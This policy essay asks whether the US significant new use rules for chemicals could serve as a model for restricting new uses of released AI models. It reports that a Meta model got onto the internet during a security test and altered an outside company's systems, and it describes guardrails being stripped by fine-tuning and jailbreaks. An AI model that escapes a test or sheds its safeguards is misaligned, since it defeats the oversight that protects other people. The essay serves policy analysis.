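# Restricting new uses of AI models after release: what the US significant new use rules for chemicals show

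## What it means to restrict a released model by use

Restricting a released AI model by use means leaving the model available but forbidding particular uses, or requiring people to give notice and wait for a review before they begin them. US chemical law has had a tool of this sort since 1976. Applying one to AI would be awkward because people have already downloaded many models to their own computers.

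### Hosted and open-weight models

A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means running an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Training produces many abilities that nobody individually specified, such as finding a flaw in a web server. Testers discover some of these abilities afterwards, but not all. Late in training, the developer usually also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon.

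Release is the point at which people outside the developer can start using the model. A hosted model, which news stories about federal policy usually call "closed", stays on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, so the developer can inspect the traffic, filter it, cut off a customer or shut the model down. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's numerical weights, and anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own or rented machines. The developer can't see those requests or recall the copies. The freedom to alter and run the model independently is also why people want open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, credits them with promoting competition and letting businesses adapt a model to specialised work.

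Much of that adaptation happens through fine-tuning, which means training a released model further, usually on a far smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own billing records until it assigns billing codes reliably. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, notes that stripping the safety controls from an open model sometimes takes only minutes, and that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. But the developer of a closed model normally runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, so it has a chance to notice the removal.

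### Why a danger can appear after release

What people can do with a model can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. A model that only writes text can describe a break-in to a computer network, but the same model can attempt one if it is connected to a web browser and a command line and run in a loop that feeds its errors back to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this point about "scaffolding", the software and hardware around a model, and a similar one about computing power. Models since OpenAI's o1, from 2024, work through a problem before answering, and they do better on many tasks when they get longer to work. A user with a bigger budget can therefore get a more capable system from the same weights.

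Fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who used a copy of a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails someone had already removed. Yoon asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered.

Users also find ways to get a model to do things it would normally refuse, called jailbreaks. Days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government saw a report from Amazon that described such a method for cybersecurity work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic replied that the method allowed only routine defensive tasks, and that older and weaker models could find the same software flaws. So an alarming report of a new dangerous ability can describe something people could already do.

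Sometimes a user finds a new use for a model without changing it. Suppose a debt collector works out that a model built for summarising documents is also very good at reading a debtor's social media posts and drafting the letter most likely to frighten that person. The developer never considered this use, and no test before release would have looked for it. This is the closest match to what chemical regulators mean by a new use. A jailbreak bypasses a safeguard, and heavy fine-tuning is arguably closer to making a new substance, so a rule written around uses may fit some of these dangers much better than others.

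### Use, user and whole model

A restriction can apply to a use, a user or a whole product. Untaxed diesel in the US is restricted by use. Farmers can buy it, dyed red, and burn it in a tractor, but they break the law if they burn it in a truck on the highway. A bar that sells beer only to people over 21 restricts by user, whatever the beer is for. The US ban on lawn darts in 1988 restricted the whole product, taking it off the market even for people who would have used it carefully.

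AI models have been restricted by use, by user and, in effect, for everyone. Developers' terms commonly restrict use by forbidding people to plan cyberattacks with a model. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on a restriction by user: in late June 2026 OpenAI, at the US government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access one by one. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also restrictions by user on paper, since they barred foreign customers, but in practice they made both models unavailable to everyone until the government lifted the controls.

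Farm fuel is dyed red, so an inspector can dip a tank and see at once that somebody has put it to the wrong use. A request to an AI model has no such marker. "Find the security hole in this code" reads the same whether it comes from the person who maintains the code or from someone who wants to rob its owner, so a developer who blocks it blocks both. CyberScoop found security professionals complaining that Fable 5's guardrails stopped a lot of routine defensive work. When purpose is hard to see, people in charge tend to check identity instead, which turns a restriction by use into a restriction by user.

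### The dispute over models, uses and companies

Lawmakers also have to decide who must comply with a rule. Supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without licences or complex technical standards, and would put the duties on whoever applies a model to, say, hiring or lending. Supporters of model-based rules would put the duties on developers and let everyone downstream use the technology as they see fit.

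Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both model rules and use rules as the main approach. They object to using training compute as the trigger for model rules. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (an amendment later added a floor of $100 million in computing costs). That same month, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller sibling, o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also hard, because it is unclear whether a training run that crashes and restarts counts twice, or whether the computing that produced artificial training data counts at all. In their view, rules on uses make every business that adopts AI pay for compliance, which slows adoption and so affects developers too.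 They cite the EU AI Act and the US state bills that followed it as examples.

They would instead regulate the conduct of large AI companies, identified by something like yearly spending on AI research, including how the companies protect algorithmic secrets and watch for sabotage by insiders. They don't want this to be the only kind of AI law, and they point out that many bad uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes.

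This is a persuasive way to supervise a laboratory, but it does much less about a model that has already been released. If an outsider downloads the weights and finds a dangerous new use, the developer's internal procedures no longer apply, and regulating the developer can only affect what it releases next. Somebody still has to decide whether the outsider may go ahead with that use.

The companies disagree, according to 高. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block the deployment of high-risk models. OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace the states' separate laws. Google has proposed that an independent body under federal oversight verify safety audits of the strongest models, while updated versions of existing laws deal with harms in particular applications, such as those to children. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which argue for open weights, oppose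 early restrictions on models themselves and warn that these would leave a few closed firms in control of the market.

### The chemical precedent

The significant new use rule, or SNUR, doesn't fit neatly on any side of that dispute, because it covers a named use of a named substance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues SNURs under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law, amended in 2016, that governs industrial chemicals. A SNUR leaves the chemical on the market and names uses that nobody may begin without notifying the agency at least 90 days ahead and waiting for its decision. It can't restrict an ongoing use, meaning one already under way when EPA proposes the rule. Existing customers can therefore carry on, and the burden falls on anyone who wants to start one of the named new uses. That arrangement is attractive for a regulator facing a general-purpose technology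 that millions of people already use harmlessly.

No one in Congress or at any agency appears to have proposed a version of the significant new use rules for AI. The comparison is still useful because EPA has solved, or failed to solve, practical problems that a rule on new AI uses would face from the start: what counts as new, how the duty passes from buyer to buyer with the product, and how to detect breaches.

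### What "approved" means for a model in December 2026

Developers release most AI models when they decide the models are ready, without anyone else's approval. The closest thing to approval in the United States is a federal review of a few of the strongest hosted models, which is officially voluntary.

The programme expanded in May 2026, when the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). It grew again on 2 June, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".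 Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Officials turned the order into a working framework and went through it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. They had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders know about it only from people in or near the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the last two conditions are not clearly defined. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only a limited set of employees may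 have access to it, and a detailed log records who opens it. The report does not specify whose employees these are. Various officials run the process, with no single agency in charge. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably never take part.

Observers differ on how voluntary this is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery it builds. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, because companies that decline face the threat of export controls. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company has no real room to refuse. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the company-based proposal, now argues that the order has become an approval regime in practice, according to the marketing and AI firm SmarterX.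 The events of June support the skeptics. When Fable 5 came back, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

Even there, officials approved a particular model with a particular set of safeguards, not a list of uses. A SNUR works because EPA can name the uses it worries about and leave the others alone. No equivalent list exists for any AI model, so a rule that confined a model to its "reviewed uses" would first have to create one.

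Open-weight models get less than this. The June order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so their exclusion comes from the unpublished framework. According to Axios, the framework leaves out open models and adds that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. Fortune (2026) and 高 also reported the exclusion, as did Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, which added that officials were thinking about ending it. These accounts agree closely, but they all rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside can check the wording. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described the White House as preparing to include powerful open models. There has been no public sign since then that it did.

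Excluding open models from the review produces odd results. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and under the reported terms that business decision alone would exempt the model from the review. MacCarthy is right that this is a poor way to decide which models to test. The usual defence of the exclusion, that testing an open model is pointless when anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, concerns what happens after release, and the framework has no measures for open models at that stage anyway.

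Foreign models are another gap. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that Trump's AI framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the open models from China's Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance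 was urging lawmakers to preserve access to these models, arguing that businesses across many industries benefit from them, partly through cheaper AI.

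## How a significant new use rule works

Most significant new use rules start with a chemical that nobody has sold in the United States before. One company notifies EPA that it wants to make the chemical, EPA agrees on conditions with that company, and the rule then applies the same conditions to everybody else. The legal basis is section 5 of TSCA (15 U.S.C. 2604), and EPA's detailed regulations are in 40 CFR part 721. A detergent ingredient that went through the whole procedure between 2020 and 2026 shows how the steps fit together.

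### The first notice

A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. A chemical counts as new if it isn't on EPA's inventory of chemicals already in US commerce. The company must submit the health and environmental information it has or could reasonably find, but section 5 doesn't require it to run tests before filing.

In fiscal year 2020 a company filed such a notice for an ethoxylated alcohol, and EPA numbered the case P-20-87. The substance is a surfactant, which helps water carry grease away, and the company intended it for hard-surface cleaners and laundry detergents. EPA later explained in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) that it had judged the substance largely by comparison. It inferred from the molecule's structure and intended use that the substance could harm the lungs and irritate the skin and eyes. It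 also had concerns about reproduction and development based on similar chemicals, and it estimated from related surfactants that the substance could poison aquatic life at concentrations above 142 parts per billion.

Before 2016, EPA often did not act on a suspicion like this. According to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination on about 20% of new chemical submissions in those years. It dropped the other 80% from review and let the chemicals go to market. The 2016 amendments require EPA to make a finding on every notice without considering costs.

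| EPA's finding | What EPA must then do | What the company may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chemical or use presents an unreasonable risk | Ban or limit it, through an order or through a proposed rule that takes effect on publication | Only what the order or rule still allows |
| EPA has too little information to evaluate it, or it may present an unreasonable risk in the absence of that information, or companies will produce it in large quantities with substantial exposure or release | Issue an order with whatever limits are necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk | Start, as long as it obeys the order, even while it is still running any tests EPA requires |
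| It is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish a statement of the finding | Start at once, even if the 90 days are not over |
| No finding by the deadline | Refund the fee, unless the company held up the review, and still reach a finding | Wait |

Under the old practice, a company could benefit from a lack of information about its chemical. Now that lack leads to an order with restrictions, and EPA warns companies that submitting a notice without test data makes such an order more likely.

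### The consent order

The order on P-20-87 took effect on 21 March 2024, somewhere between three and a half and four and a half years after the notice. EPA had found that the surfactant might present an unreasonable risk and that it lacked the information to say more. The agency negotiates the terms of such orders with the company, which is why people call them consent orders. This one let the company go ahead on these conditions:

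- Nobody uses the substance except as a surfactant in hard-surface cleaners and laundry detergents.
- Consumer products contain less than 3% of it.
- Workers who might breathe it wear a respirator with a protection factor of at least 1,000, meaning that the wearer should inhale no more than a thousandth of the concentration in the room. Workers who might touch it wear protective equipment.
- Releases do not push its concentration in surface water above 142 parts per billion.
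- Labels and safety data sheets carry health warnings.

An order can also require a company to produce the missing information while it makes or imports the chemical. EPA's *Modification of Significant New Use Rules of Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) describes an engine-oil additive whose maker had to stop production after six months unless it tested whether the additive causes allergic sensitisation. The company ran the test, and the additive was a sensitiser. The maker of an ingredient for inks and coatings could import only 61,000 kilograms before it had to submit toxicity tests.

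A consent order binds only the company that signs it. Once that company starts production, EPA adds the chemical to the inventory and it no longer counts as new. A competitor could then make the same surfactant without notifying anyone, and sell it in a bathroom spray at a concentration of 10%.

### Extending the conditions to everyone else

The SNUR closes that gap. Within 90 days of issuing an order like this one, EPA must consider whether to write a rule that would treat any departure from the order's conditions as a significant new use. It must then either start the rulemaking or publish its reasons for not doing so.

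EPA can't simply declare a use significant. Section 5(a)(2) requires it to consider all the relevant factors, including these four:

- the volume of the chemical that companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of people's exposure, or the environment's
- how far the use increases the size and duration of that exposure
- the ways in which companies can be expected to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

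All four factors are about quantity and exposure. The list is not exhaustive, and EPA also considers toxicity. The user's purpose isn't on the list either, though it would matter a great deal in a rule about AI. EPA can issue a SNUR without finding that the new use is dangerous. The rule only requires people to ask first, so that EPA can assess the risk when it has an actual plan to look at.

EPA issues a SNUR through the ordinary federal notice-and-comment process. It publishes a proposal, gives the public about 30 days to comment, then responds and publishes a final rule. It handles chemicals in batches to save effort. The surfactant was one of 35 substances in a proposal of 4 April 2025, with comments due by 5 May. The proposal came more than a year after the consent order, although the docket number suggests that EPA had opened the file in 2024. A SNUR cannot restrict ongoing uses, and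 the proposal date was the cutoff for which uses counted as ongoing. Any company that started one of the listed uses after 4 April would have to stop when the rule took effect, file a notice and wait for EPA's review.

The final version appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 4 November and took effect on 5 January 2026. The comments changed very little. One led EPA to add a missing warning about respiratory sensitisation to the entry for another chemical, and the agency also corrected several of its own omissions.

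Outsiders can't always read a SNUR in full, because companies often claim a chemical's identity or a designated use as a trade secret. The November batch includes entries as vague as "Alken-1-ol (generic)". These rules can still bind a business that can't see the hidden details. To find out whether its plan is covered, the business has to show EPA that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical, and EPA then reveals the details to that business alone.

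### Who has to file, and what it costs

The binding text on the surfactant, section 721.12078, defines departures from the order's conditions as significant new uses. These include processing the surfactant to 3% or more in a consumer product, handling it without the required respirators, and using it for anything except hard-surface cleaners and laundry detergents.

A paint manufacturer that wants to use the surfactant to help pigment spread evenly has to file a significant new use notice (SNUN). So does a laundry brand that wants to raise the concentration in its household detergent from 2% to 5%, even though laundry detergent is a permitted application. A rival brand that stays at 2% and follows the workplace and water rules doesn't have to file. Neither does a family doing its washing, because the duty falls on companies that manufacture, import or process the chemical. The original company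 must also file a SNUN before it starts any of the designated uses, because its consent order already requires this.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice requirements and procedures* sets out the timing. The 90 days are calendar days, and a company that hasn't heard from EPA when they end still doesn't have permission. EPA must publish the chemical's name, usually a generic one, and the uses the company listed within five working days of receiving the notice. EPA can make the same findings as for a new chemical. A company that only wants to test the market can apply for an exemption if it can show the trial will not present any unreasonable risk.

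The fee for a notice is $37,000, or $6,480 for a small business. EPA estimates that preparing and submitting the notice brings the total to about $45,000, or $14,500 for a small business. The paperwork therefore costs roughly $8,000 either way, and it takes between 30 and 170 hours. EPA's newest estimates, in the Federal Register's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-2)* from April 2026, are almost the same at $45,496 and $14,976. Exporters must also submit a one-time notice, costing about $106, for the first shipment of the chemical to each country.

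Very few companies file notices under these rules. SNURs cover more than 1,000 chemicals, yet EPA received 7 notices in fiscal year 2020, 9 in each of the next two years, 23 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. EPA cites these figures to argue that the rules cost small firms little, and they do give that argument some support. But the numbers could also be low because the rules discourage companies from pursuing useful new applications, or because some companies start them without filing.

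### Why permission covers only one company

If the paint manufacturer files its notice and EPA agrees, on condition that its workers wear respirators, a second paint manufacturer with an identical plan still can't start. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* says that, until the agency amends the SNUR, other manufacturers and processors must submit their own notices before they begin the same use. This requirement also applies to the first company's own customers.

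EPA's decision covers one notice, and the statute then allows "the submitter" to begin. The SNUR is a regulation, so it still applies to everyone else until EPA changes it through another round of notice and comment. Keeping the rule in place also has a practical purpose, because any conditions on the permission bind only the company that received it. If the use were immediately open to everyone, competitors could do the same thing without having to provide respirators.

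For example, EPA issued a SNUR in September 2012 on an acrylate used in coatings and inks that harden under ultraviolet light. The rule covered domestic manufacture and any use other than the one in the original notice. EPA later received four SNUNs for the acrylate.

| Notice | Use | EPA received it | EPA issued its order | Wait | Limit in surface water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SN-17-5 | UV-cured coatings and printing inks, imported only | 27 January 2017 | 2 August 2017 | 6 months | 1 part per billion |
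| SN-20-7 | UV-cured coatings and printing inks, made in the US, plus a confidential use | 21 July 2020 | 18 September 2023 | 38 months | 12 parts per billion |
| SN-21-4 | A confidential use as a monomer, a building block for plastics | 31 March 2021 | 16 August 2022 | 16 months | 12 parts per billion |
| SN-23-7 | UV-cured coatings and inks, adhesives, composites, 3D printing and others | 9 January 2023 | 19 July 2024 | 18 months | 11 parts per billion |

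Three of the four notices covered coatings and inks, and EPA reviewed that use from the beginning each time. The 2017 order allowed one-twelfth of the water concentration that the 2023 order did and prohibited domestic manufacture, which the 2023 order permitted. EPA based each of the four orders on a finding of insufficient information.

In October 2025, more than eight years after the first order, EPA proposed adding these decisions to the SNUR. The amendment would let anyone make the acrylate domestically and use it in coatings, inks, adhesives, composites and 3D printing without filing. Making or using the acrylate without protective equipment, causing its concentration in surface water to exceed 11 parts per billion, or putting it in a consumer product would each be a significant new use.

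The same proposal dealt with a solvent for inkjet printing. EPA received a notice for its use as an ink-fixing agent on 30 January 2013 and decided that this use would not present an unreasonable risk. EPA attached no conditions that a later amendment would need to copy, yet it took until 2025 to propose removing the use from the rule. In the meantime, a second company with the same plan would have had to pay the fee and go through the review, with no benefit that I can see.

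Companies can reduce the effect by filing together. A manufacturer and several of its customers may submit a joint notice. The 2020 notice on the acrylate had two such partners, whose names EPA keeps confidential. Joint filing helps businesses that already know one another, but not a competitor that later wants to start the same use.

EPA has recently tried to reduce repeated reviews of new chemicals. Companies wanted to sell cobalt-based materials for battery cathodes, but the first reviews hadn't finished, so none of the chemicals was on the inventory yet and every company needed its own review. EPA received seven notices for one of these substances and five for another. In 2026 it wrote a single scientific assessment and a standard set of restrictions for the whole family, and in April it proposed SNURs that would apply those restrictions to everyone. This is a sensible fix, and it works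 because the materials are so alike.

### Ninety days on paper

The statute gives EPA 90 days to decide on a notice, and the agency can extend that by up to 90 more for good cause. A decision should therefore take at most 180 days.

Actual reviews take much longer. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review in January 2026 in its *New Chemicals Analysis*. EPA had held 409 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for a year or more. The association wants faster reviews, so it has a reason to publicise the delay, but Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemical regulation, also gave the average review time as multiple years. EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before.

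The firm found it promising that the 18 new chemicals submitted and decided in fiscal 2025 waited under six months on average. This is weak evidence because a notice that EPA received and decided within one fiscal year can't have waited longer than a year, so the average excludes the slow cases. By the firm's count, the backlog effectively grew by 19 cases in fiscal 2025, although the American Chemistry Council credited EPA in January 2026 with modest progress in reducing it.

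These figures mostly describe new chemicals, but SNUNs go through the same reviewers and steps. Reviews of the acrylate's four notices took between 6 and 38 months, and even the quickest ran slightly past the 180-day maximum.

The law gives a company very little help when EPA is late. EPA must refund the fee and still make a decision, but the company can't start until it does. A $37,000 refund is small compared with three years of lost sales, and it puts little pressure on EPA. Congress could have let companies start if EPA hadn't decided within 180 days, which would have restored something close to the old system, in which most chemicals went to market without a finding. Instead, it chose to make the company that wants to do something new bear the losses from delay.

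*Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law extended EPA's power to charge these fees only until 11 December 2026, after Congress postponed a set of targeted amendments to TSCA with the midterm elections approaching. If the power lapses, EPA would have to run the programme on its annual appropriations alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

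### What the procedure takes for granted

The system depends on EPA knowing whom to hold responsible. A company needs a factory to make a surfactant, and an importer has to certify in the customs entry that the shipment complies with TSCA. Even the battery materials, a crowded case, produced seven notices for one substance, which a small team can handle one by one. The company that hosts an AI model is just as easy to find, but it is harder to find the people who download an open-weight model, any of whom could start a new use at home.

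A chemical is also a physical thing that somebody has to buy, move and store, so EPA can set limits that a laboratory can check, such as 3% of a bottle or 142 parts per billion of river water. EPA can also tell when the danger has passed, and several rules in the November batch stop applying once the substance has completely reacted or cured. The proposed battery rules mostly stop applying when the material is sealed inside a battery, and apply again when somebody shreds the battery and makes dust. Nobody has a similar measurement for how far a model is being used for extortion, and copying a model's weights doesn't use them up.

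Finally, somebody at EPA has to be able to judge the proposed use. EPA's *PMN Review Process* lists a "Structure Activity Team", which predicts how a molecule will behave from its structure and from similar molecules. This let reviewers reach a limit of 142 parts per billion for a surfactant that the company had not tested on aquatic life. When reviewers remain unsure, they can still reduce exposure. A good respirator protects a worker's lungs even if nobody knows exactly what the vapour does to them, so EPA can often approve uses with little information.

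Reviewers of AI could also compare a new model with earlier ones, but less reliably. Two requests to use the same weights can carry very different risks depending on the scaffolding around the model, so a reviewer would have to understand the applicant's entire system to assess the risk.

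## Deciding which uses count as new

A SNUR cannot cover an ongoing use because the law requires 90 days' notice before a use begins. So EPA has to find out whether each use it wants to list is already happening, and remove any that are.

Once a use is exempt because it is already ongoing, it is exempt for every company. In an example from 6 January 2025, EPA had proposed to list the use of a certain chemical in consumer architectural coatings, such as house paint, as a significant new use (Federal Register, 2025). A commenter reported that this use was already ongoing, so EPA dropped it from the final rule, and any paint company may now use the chemical this way without filing. For a second chemical, EPA had proposed to restrict any use that makes dust, mist or spray. After another commenter reported an ongoing use, EPA replaced that restriction with one that makes it a significant new use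 to let people work with the chemical without specified respirators. EPA can therefore sometimes keep part of a rule by defining the new use differently.

### The cut-off date

EPA takes months or years to turn a proposal into a final rule. If every use that began before the final rule counted as ongoing, a company could read the proposal and start a use during the comment period to exempt it from the rule. EPA has prevented this since April 1990 by making the day it publishes the proposal the cut-off, so a company that starts a use after that date has to stop when the final rule takes effect. A use that was ongoing on the cut-off date can also count as new if it has ended by the time EPA issues the final rule.

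Years can pass between a proposed rule and the final one. EPA proposed the house-paint restriction on 6 December 2019, and the final rule took effect on 7 March 2025. A company that began one of the listed uses in January 2020 could have sold its product lawfully for five years and then had to stop production. Few manufacturers would invest on those terms, which is presumably why EPA calls such late starts unlikely. The same cut-off would deter AI users much less. Someone who finds a new use for a model may have spent only an afternoon on it, and would probably have moved on to a newer model by the time a rule took effect.

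For a new chemical, the consent order binds only the first maker, and the proposed rule comes later. For the detergent surfactant, the gap was more than a year. Once the first company had started production, a competitor could have begun a restricted use during that gap and so made it an ongoing use.

Chemicals that have been on the market for decades have no consent order behind them, so EPA took a different approach to some PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals, some of which researchers have linked to cancer. The main makers and processors had promised, through the PFOA Stewardship Program, to phase out a list of these chemicals by the end of 2015. EPA proposed its rule in January of that year, but the final version, *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances; Significant New Use Rule* (2020), set the cut-off for deciding which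 uses of the listed chemicals were new at 31 December 2015. The old uses should have ended by then, and the rule would stop anyone from restarting them without telling EPA. For other long-chain PFAS, including PFOA, the cut-off was the date of the proposal, 21 January 2015. A regulator could do the same with AI developers by first getting them to withdraw a use voluntarily and then writing a rule against restarting it.

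### Inhance v. EPA

The PFAS rule led to the main court case on what "new" means. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, fluorinates plastic containers to stop their contents from leaking out and other substances from getting in. The company treats up to 200 million containers a year, for products such as household cleaners, pesticides and fuel, according to *EPA ditches ‘forever chemicals’ suit* (Borst, 2024). The process also unintentionally creates PFAS.

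Inhance has used that process since 1983. Judge Cory Wilson (2024), in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that neither the company nor EPA knew the process made PFAS until March 2022, nearly two years after EPA finalised the rule. While writing the rule, EPA had asked companies to report their ongoing uses and had exempted the ones it accepted, but Inhance had not reported any.

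EPA started investigating after PFAS turned up in an insecticide stored in one of Inhance's containers. In March 2022 it told the company to change the process or stop it. Inhance did neither. In December 2022 it filed significant new use notices while insisting that the rule did not apply to it, and the government sued it in federal court in Pennsylvania. A year later EPA ruled on the notices with two orders. The first prohibited Inhance from making or processing three PFAS, including PFOA, because EPA had concluded that only a ban on manufacture would prevent the risk, according to ASDWA's *EPA Takes Action Under TSCA to Halt Use of PFAS* (2023). The second barred it from making or processing six others at least until it had done further tests. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it and challenged them in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

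TSCA does not define "new". Inhance said it meant "having recently come into existence", or not existing before. EPA said it could also mean "not previously known", which would cover any use the agency had not known about. EPA took its definition from dictionaries of 1976 and 1978, about when Congress passed the Act, while Inhance used current online ones. Wilson did not comment on the difference.

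On 21 March 2024 the court threw out both orders against Inhance. Wilson relied first on the text. Companies must give notice before they make or process a chemical for a new use, and EPA must consider factors such as "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods, which makes little sense for a process that has run for decades. He also relied on the structure of the Act, because Congress had written a separate section for existing uses. On EPA's reading, the agency could skip that section whenever it discovered an old use it had missed.

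Wilson's other reason was fair notice, the principle that an agency must tell people what its rules require before punishing them for a violation. Both versions of the PFAS rule listed industries the rule might affect, such as carpet mills and oil refineries, but neither included fluorination, so Inhance had no reason to think it should report anything.

Even Inhance accepted that EPA could still act under section 6 of TSCA, which applies to any chemical, regardless of how old its uses are. Wilson described this as the more rigorous process, because EPA has to weigh a chemical's harms against its benefits and the economic consequences of a restriction. Under the current statute, EPA considers costs when it chooses the restriction, but not when it decides whether the risk is unreasonable.

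### EPA's side, and what has followed

There was a practical case for EPA's reading. The agency cannot inspect every factory before it writes a rule, so it publishes a proposal and relies on companies to report their existing uses. A company that does so takes on paperwork and perhaps unwelcome attention. If unreported uses are exempt as well, a company loses nothing by staying silent. Inhance can reply that it lacked fair notice, because it says it did not know it had anything to report. But Wilson's definition of "new" does not depend on what the company knew, so a use that a firm had deliberately hidden would also count as old. EPA could add that its list of industries was explicitly incomplete. It also argued that Inhance was challenging the 2020 rule years too late, but the court dismissed that argument in a footnote.

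People also disagree about when anyone first knew that Inhance's process caused the contamination. Two advocacy groups in the case, the Center for Environmental Health and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), traced the contamination to the process in 2020, according to PEER's *EPA ditches forever chemicals suit*. ASDWA, an association of state drinking-water officials, dates EPA's own discovery to 2019. Either date would weaken the claim that nobody knew until 2022, although both are well after EPA proposed the rule.

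The court's reading of the statute is stronger than EPA's. Under EPA's definition, the legality of a forty-year-old business would depend on what officials had heard about it. But the ruling shifts some of the work of finding old uses from companies to the agency. *What's New?*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that represented Inhance, makes the same point and adds that the burden shifts "at least in some cases". One of the three judges, Judge Graves, agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

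In the *United States' Brief on How This Case Should Proceed* (2024), filed on 8 April, the government's lawyers asked the Pennsylvania court to keep the enforcement case on hold while they decided whether to seek further review. On 13 May they moved to drop the case instead. Sussman noted that the Pennsylvania court did not have to follow the Fifth Circuit, so EPA gave up a chance to persuade another court to accept its definition.

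The advocacy groups then turned to section 6, petitioning EPA in April 2024 to ban three PFAS formed during fluorination. EPA granted the petition on 10 July and promised to begin a proceeding promptly. It started in September by asking the public how many fluorinated containers there were, where they were and what people used them for. The groups sued to force faster action. National Law Review's *District Court Dismisses Suit Seeking TSCA Section 6 Rule* (2024) reports that a district court dismissed the suit that December, holding that EPA had done everything the law strictly required. Desharnais's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion of Associational Standing* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026 for a different reason. Neither group had members in the usual sense, and the court would not let them sue on behalf of their board, supporters and staff.

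Two and a half years after the ruling, PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026) reported that companies were still making the containers and that EPA was fighting the groups' efforts to stop them. It also reported that EPA had deleted a statement from its website that companies had phased out making and importing PFOA in the United States, nearly eleven months after PEER's complaint. The new text says that companies "may" produce, import and use quantities of it. If EPA can be wrong for years about whether anyone makes one of the most closely watched chemicals in the country, an AI regulator is unlikely to have a complete list of what people do with a chatbot.

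### Unrecorded uses of a general model

A released AI model is more like PFAS than like the detergent surfactant, because many people are using it before any regulator proposes a rule, and they start much faster. If a model gains a million users in its first month and one in ten thousand has it try to break into a stranger's website, a hundred people have already used it that way, and probably none of them has told anyone. Under the Fifth Circuit's definition, that use would no longer count as new.

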